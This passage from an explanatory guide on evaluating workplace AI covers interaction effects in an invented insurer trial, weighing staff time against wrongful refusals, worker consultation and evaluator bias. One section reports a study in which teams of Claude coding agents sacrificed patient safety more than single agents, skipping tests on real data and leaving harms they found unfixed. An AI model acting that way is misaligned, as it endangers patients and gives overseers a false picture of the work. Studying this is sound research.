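Sharon Parker, a professor of work design, and her colleagues think employers should design the technology and the work together, according to UNSW BusinessThink. If they are right, testing one remedy at a time can give the wrong answer.

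Suppose handlers in the invented office act on 40% of the assistant's correct warnings. The insurer could redesign the warning to name the missing document and the policy clause that requires it, or it could coach handlers on what to do after a warning. It randomly assigns its 24 teams to four groups of six.

| Correct warnings acted on (invented) | No coaching | Coaching | Gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
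| Current warning | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Redesigned warning | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| Gain from redesign | 5 points | 20 points | |

If the effects of the two remedies simply added together, using both would raise the result from 40% to 65%, with 5 points from the redesign and 20 from the coaching. The actual result is 80%. The extra 15 points are the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of one remedy depends on the other. A possible explanation is that handlers without coaching don't know what to do with the details in the new warning, while coached handlers with the old warning must spend time looking for those details. *Existing Knowledge of Medication Error Must Be Better Translated* similarly argues that education is necessary in hospitals but is unlikely to change habits if the workplace makes the safer method difficult.

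An insurer that tested the redesign alone would see a 5-point gain and probably abandon it. After coaching, the same redesign adds 20 points. The average gain, 12.5 points, would not help much either, because no handler works under average conditions. The insurer needs to know how much the redesign adds to the coaching it plans to provide.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely. Suppose the test runs for eight weeks and yields 540 correct warnings in each group. With a within-team correlation of 0.02, the 15-point interaction has a margin of error of about 13 points. The redesign alone adds 5 points, give or take 10, which is consistent with no effect. But adding the redesign to coaching adds 20 points, give or take 9, which is clear enough to act on.

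The office should also count how many wrong warnings handlers obey. It should follow the groups for longer than eight weeks, because the effect of coaching may fade while the redesigned warning stays on the screen.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

Changing who is responsible for what can help AI agents too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In one task, an agent or team had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching that many cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents and teams would sacrifice.

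Each ordinary team had a manager agent and eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic. Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by a team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Using a more capable model therefore does not reliably prevent the additional loss of safety in teams.

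Group chats helped with some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to edit any part of it, was more effective. The researchers also had the manager write a safety document for the team, and combining this document with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy.

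The researchers tried the lead and the document separately and together, which makes this a two-by-two test. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Task | Safety lead | Safety document | Both | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 41.6 |
| News | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

On the sepsis task, the two remedies together achieved less than the sum of their separate gains, perhaps because each left less for the other to fix. On the news task, they achieved slightly more than the sum, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An employer can't assume that remedies will strengthen each other as they do in the invented office.

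Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and to fix a harm they found. Differences in testing and in finding and fixing harms accounted for 84% of the average sepsis gap but only 16% of the news gap, so something else must matter on the news task. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so even the 84% figure does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

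A higher safety score could mean a more cautious program rather than a better one, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. The study covered only Claude models, had support from an Anthropic programme and included researchers from the company. The researchers assigned the new roles by editing the agents' instructions. For an employer, that would count as a redesign, but it needed no new model, so an office that runs teams of agents could try it cheaply on its own tasks.

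### Weigh gains against harms that share no unit

There is no natural way to convert wrongful refusals into staff hours, so the table lists them separately. The last column counts only wrongly refused customers who never complain, because the time figures already include rework on claims that come back.

| Invented option | Net staff time saved per day | Claims reopened | Wrongly refused customers who never complain, per day |
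|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant on all claims | 151 hours | 6% | 30 |
| Use it on simple claims only | 159 hours | 4.4% | 15 |
| Withdraw it | 0 | 4% | 10 |

The insurer can start with the limits it set before launch. Using the assistant on all claims breaks the 5% limit on reopenings. It is also worse than restriction in every column, so the insurer can reject it without deciding how much a refusal matters.

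Compared with withdrawal, restriction saves 159 hours a day but leaves five more people without money they are owed, or about 32 hours saved for each additional person affected. Nobody can calculate whether that trade-off is acceptable, but stating it this way at least makes the people who decide say openly that they accept it.

Sometimes they can use part of the gain to reduce the harm. Second handlers could use 60 of the 159 hours saved to decide 120 of the riskiest refusals again each day. If they found more than five of the mistakes that customers would not have reported, restriction would leave fewer people wrongly refused than withdrawal does now. The office would still save 99 hours. If the office can't find a repair like this and the options remain close, it makes sense to prefer the one that is easier to reverse.

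### Who decides and what say workers have

The decision should be made by someone responsible for the complaints and phone teams as well as the handlers, not by the manager who promised a 15% saving alone. Otherwise, no one will be responsible for costs that move between teams. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement advises teams to take each proposed remedy to a senior leader. If the leader refuses, the team records the reason and chooses another remedy if needed. Each approved remedy has a deadline and a named person responsible for it.

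The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989) requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect their safety and health. Safety representatives can also propose measures, and employers may not put them at a disadvantage for doing so. The directive also requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce the harm from monotonous work and work at a set pace. But consultation does not give workers a veto, and the directive does not cover harms to customers.

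Kawakami and colleagues want workers to have a say in whether and when an employer withdraws a system. They suggest paying workers for their time and approaching them through unions or advocates, since managers may choose the people least likely to object. They warn that an employer can use a token consultation to justify a decision it has already made. The insurer could guard against this by letting handlers' representatives add an option to the list, see the full results and publish a dissent alongside the decision. Handlers should not decide alone, because they might prefer an assistant that makes their work easier but harms customers.

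### Keep the evaluator's stake out of the result

An evaluator with a stake in the result can distort it without falsifying anything. In the invented office, a supplier that tested the assistant only on simple claims would report a net saving of 3.55 minutes. A handler who disliked the assistant and tested it only on complex claims would report a loss of 0.7 minutes. Both figures would be correct, but the saving across the whole office is 2.7 minutes. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that users help evaluate a tool but warns that they will pick the hardest parts of their work for the test. Both sides can help choose the measures, but the claims should then be drawn at random.

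The choice of measure can have the same effect. In the child-protection case, managers compared how well workers and the model predicted the developers' target, although the workers' job was to judge something else. Before collecting data, an evaluator should therefore ask the people who do the work what a correct decision is, and write down the planned analysis along with the harm limits.

Hiring an outsider helps only if the outsider is free to report bad news. A consultant who hopes to win the contract for the next phase has a stake in the result too, so the employer should agree the fee in advance and promise to release the findings whatever they are. Insiders are not always biased in favour of their own project; the team that introduced ChatAI also recommended closing it.
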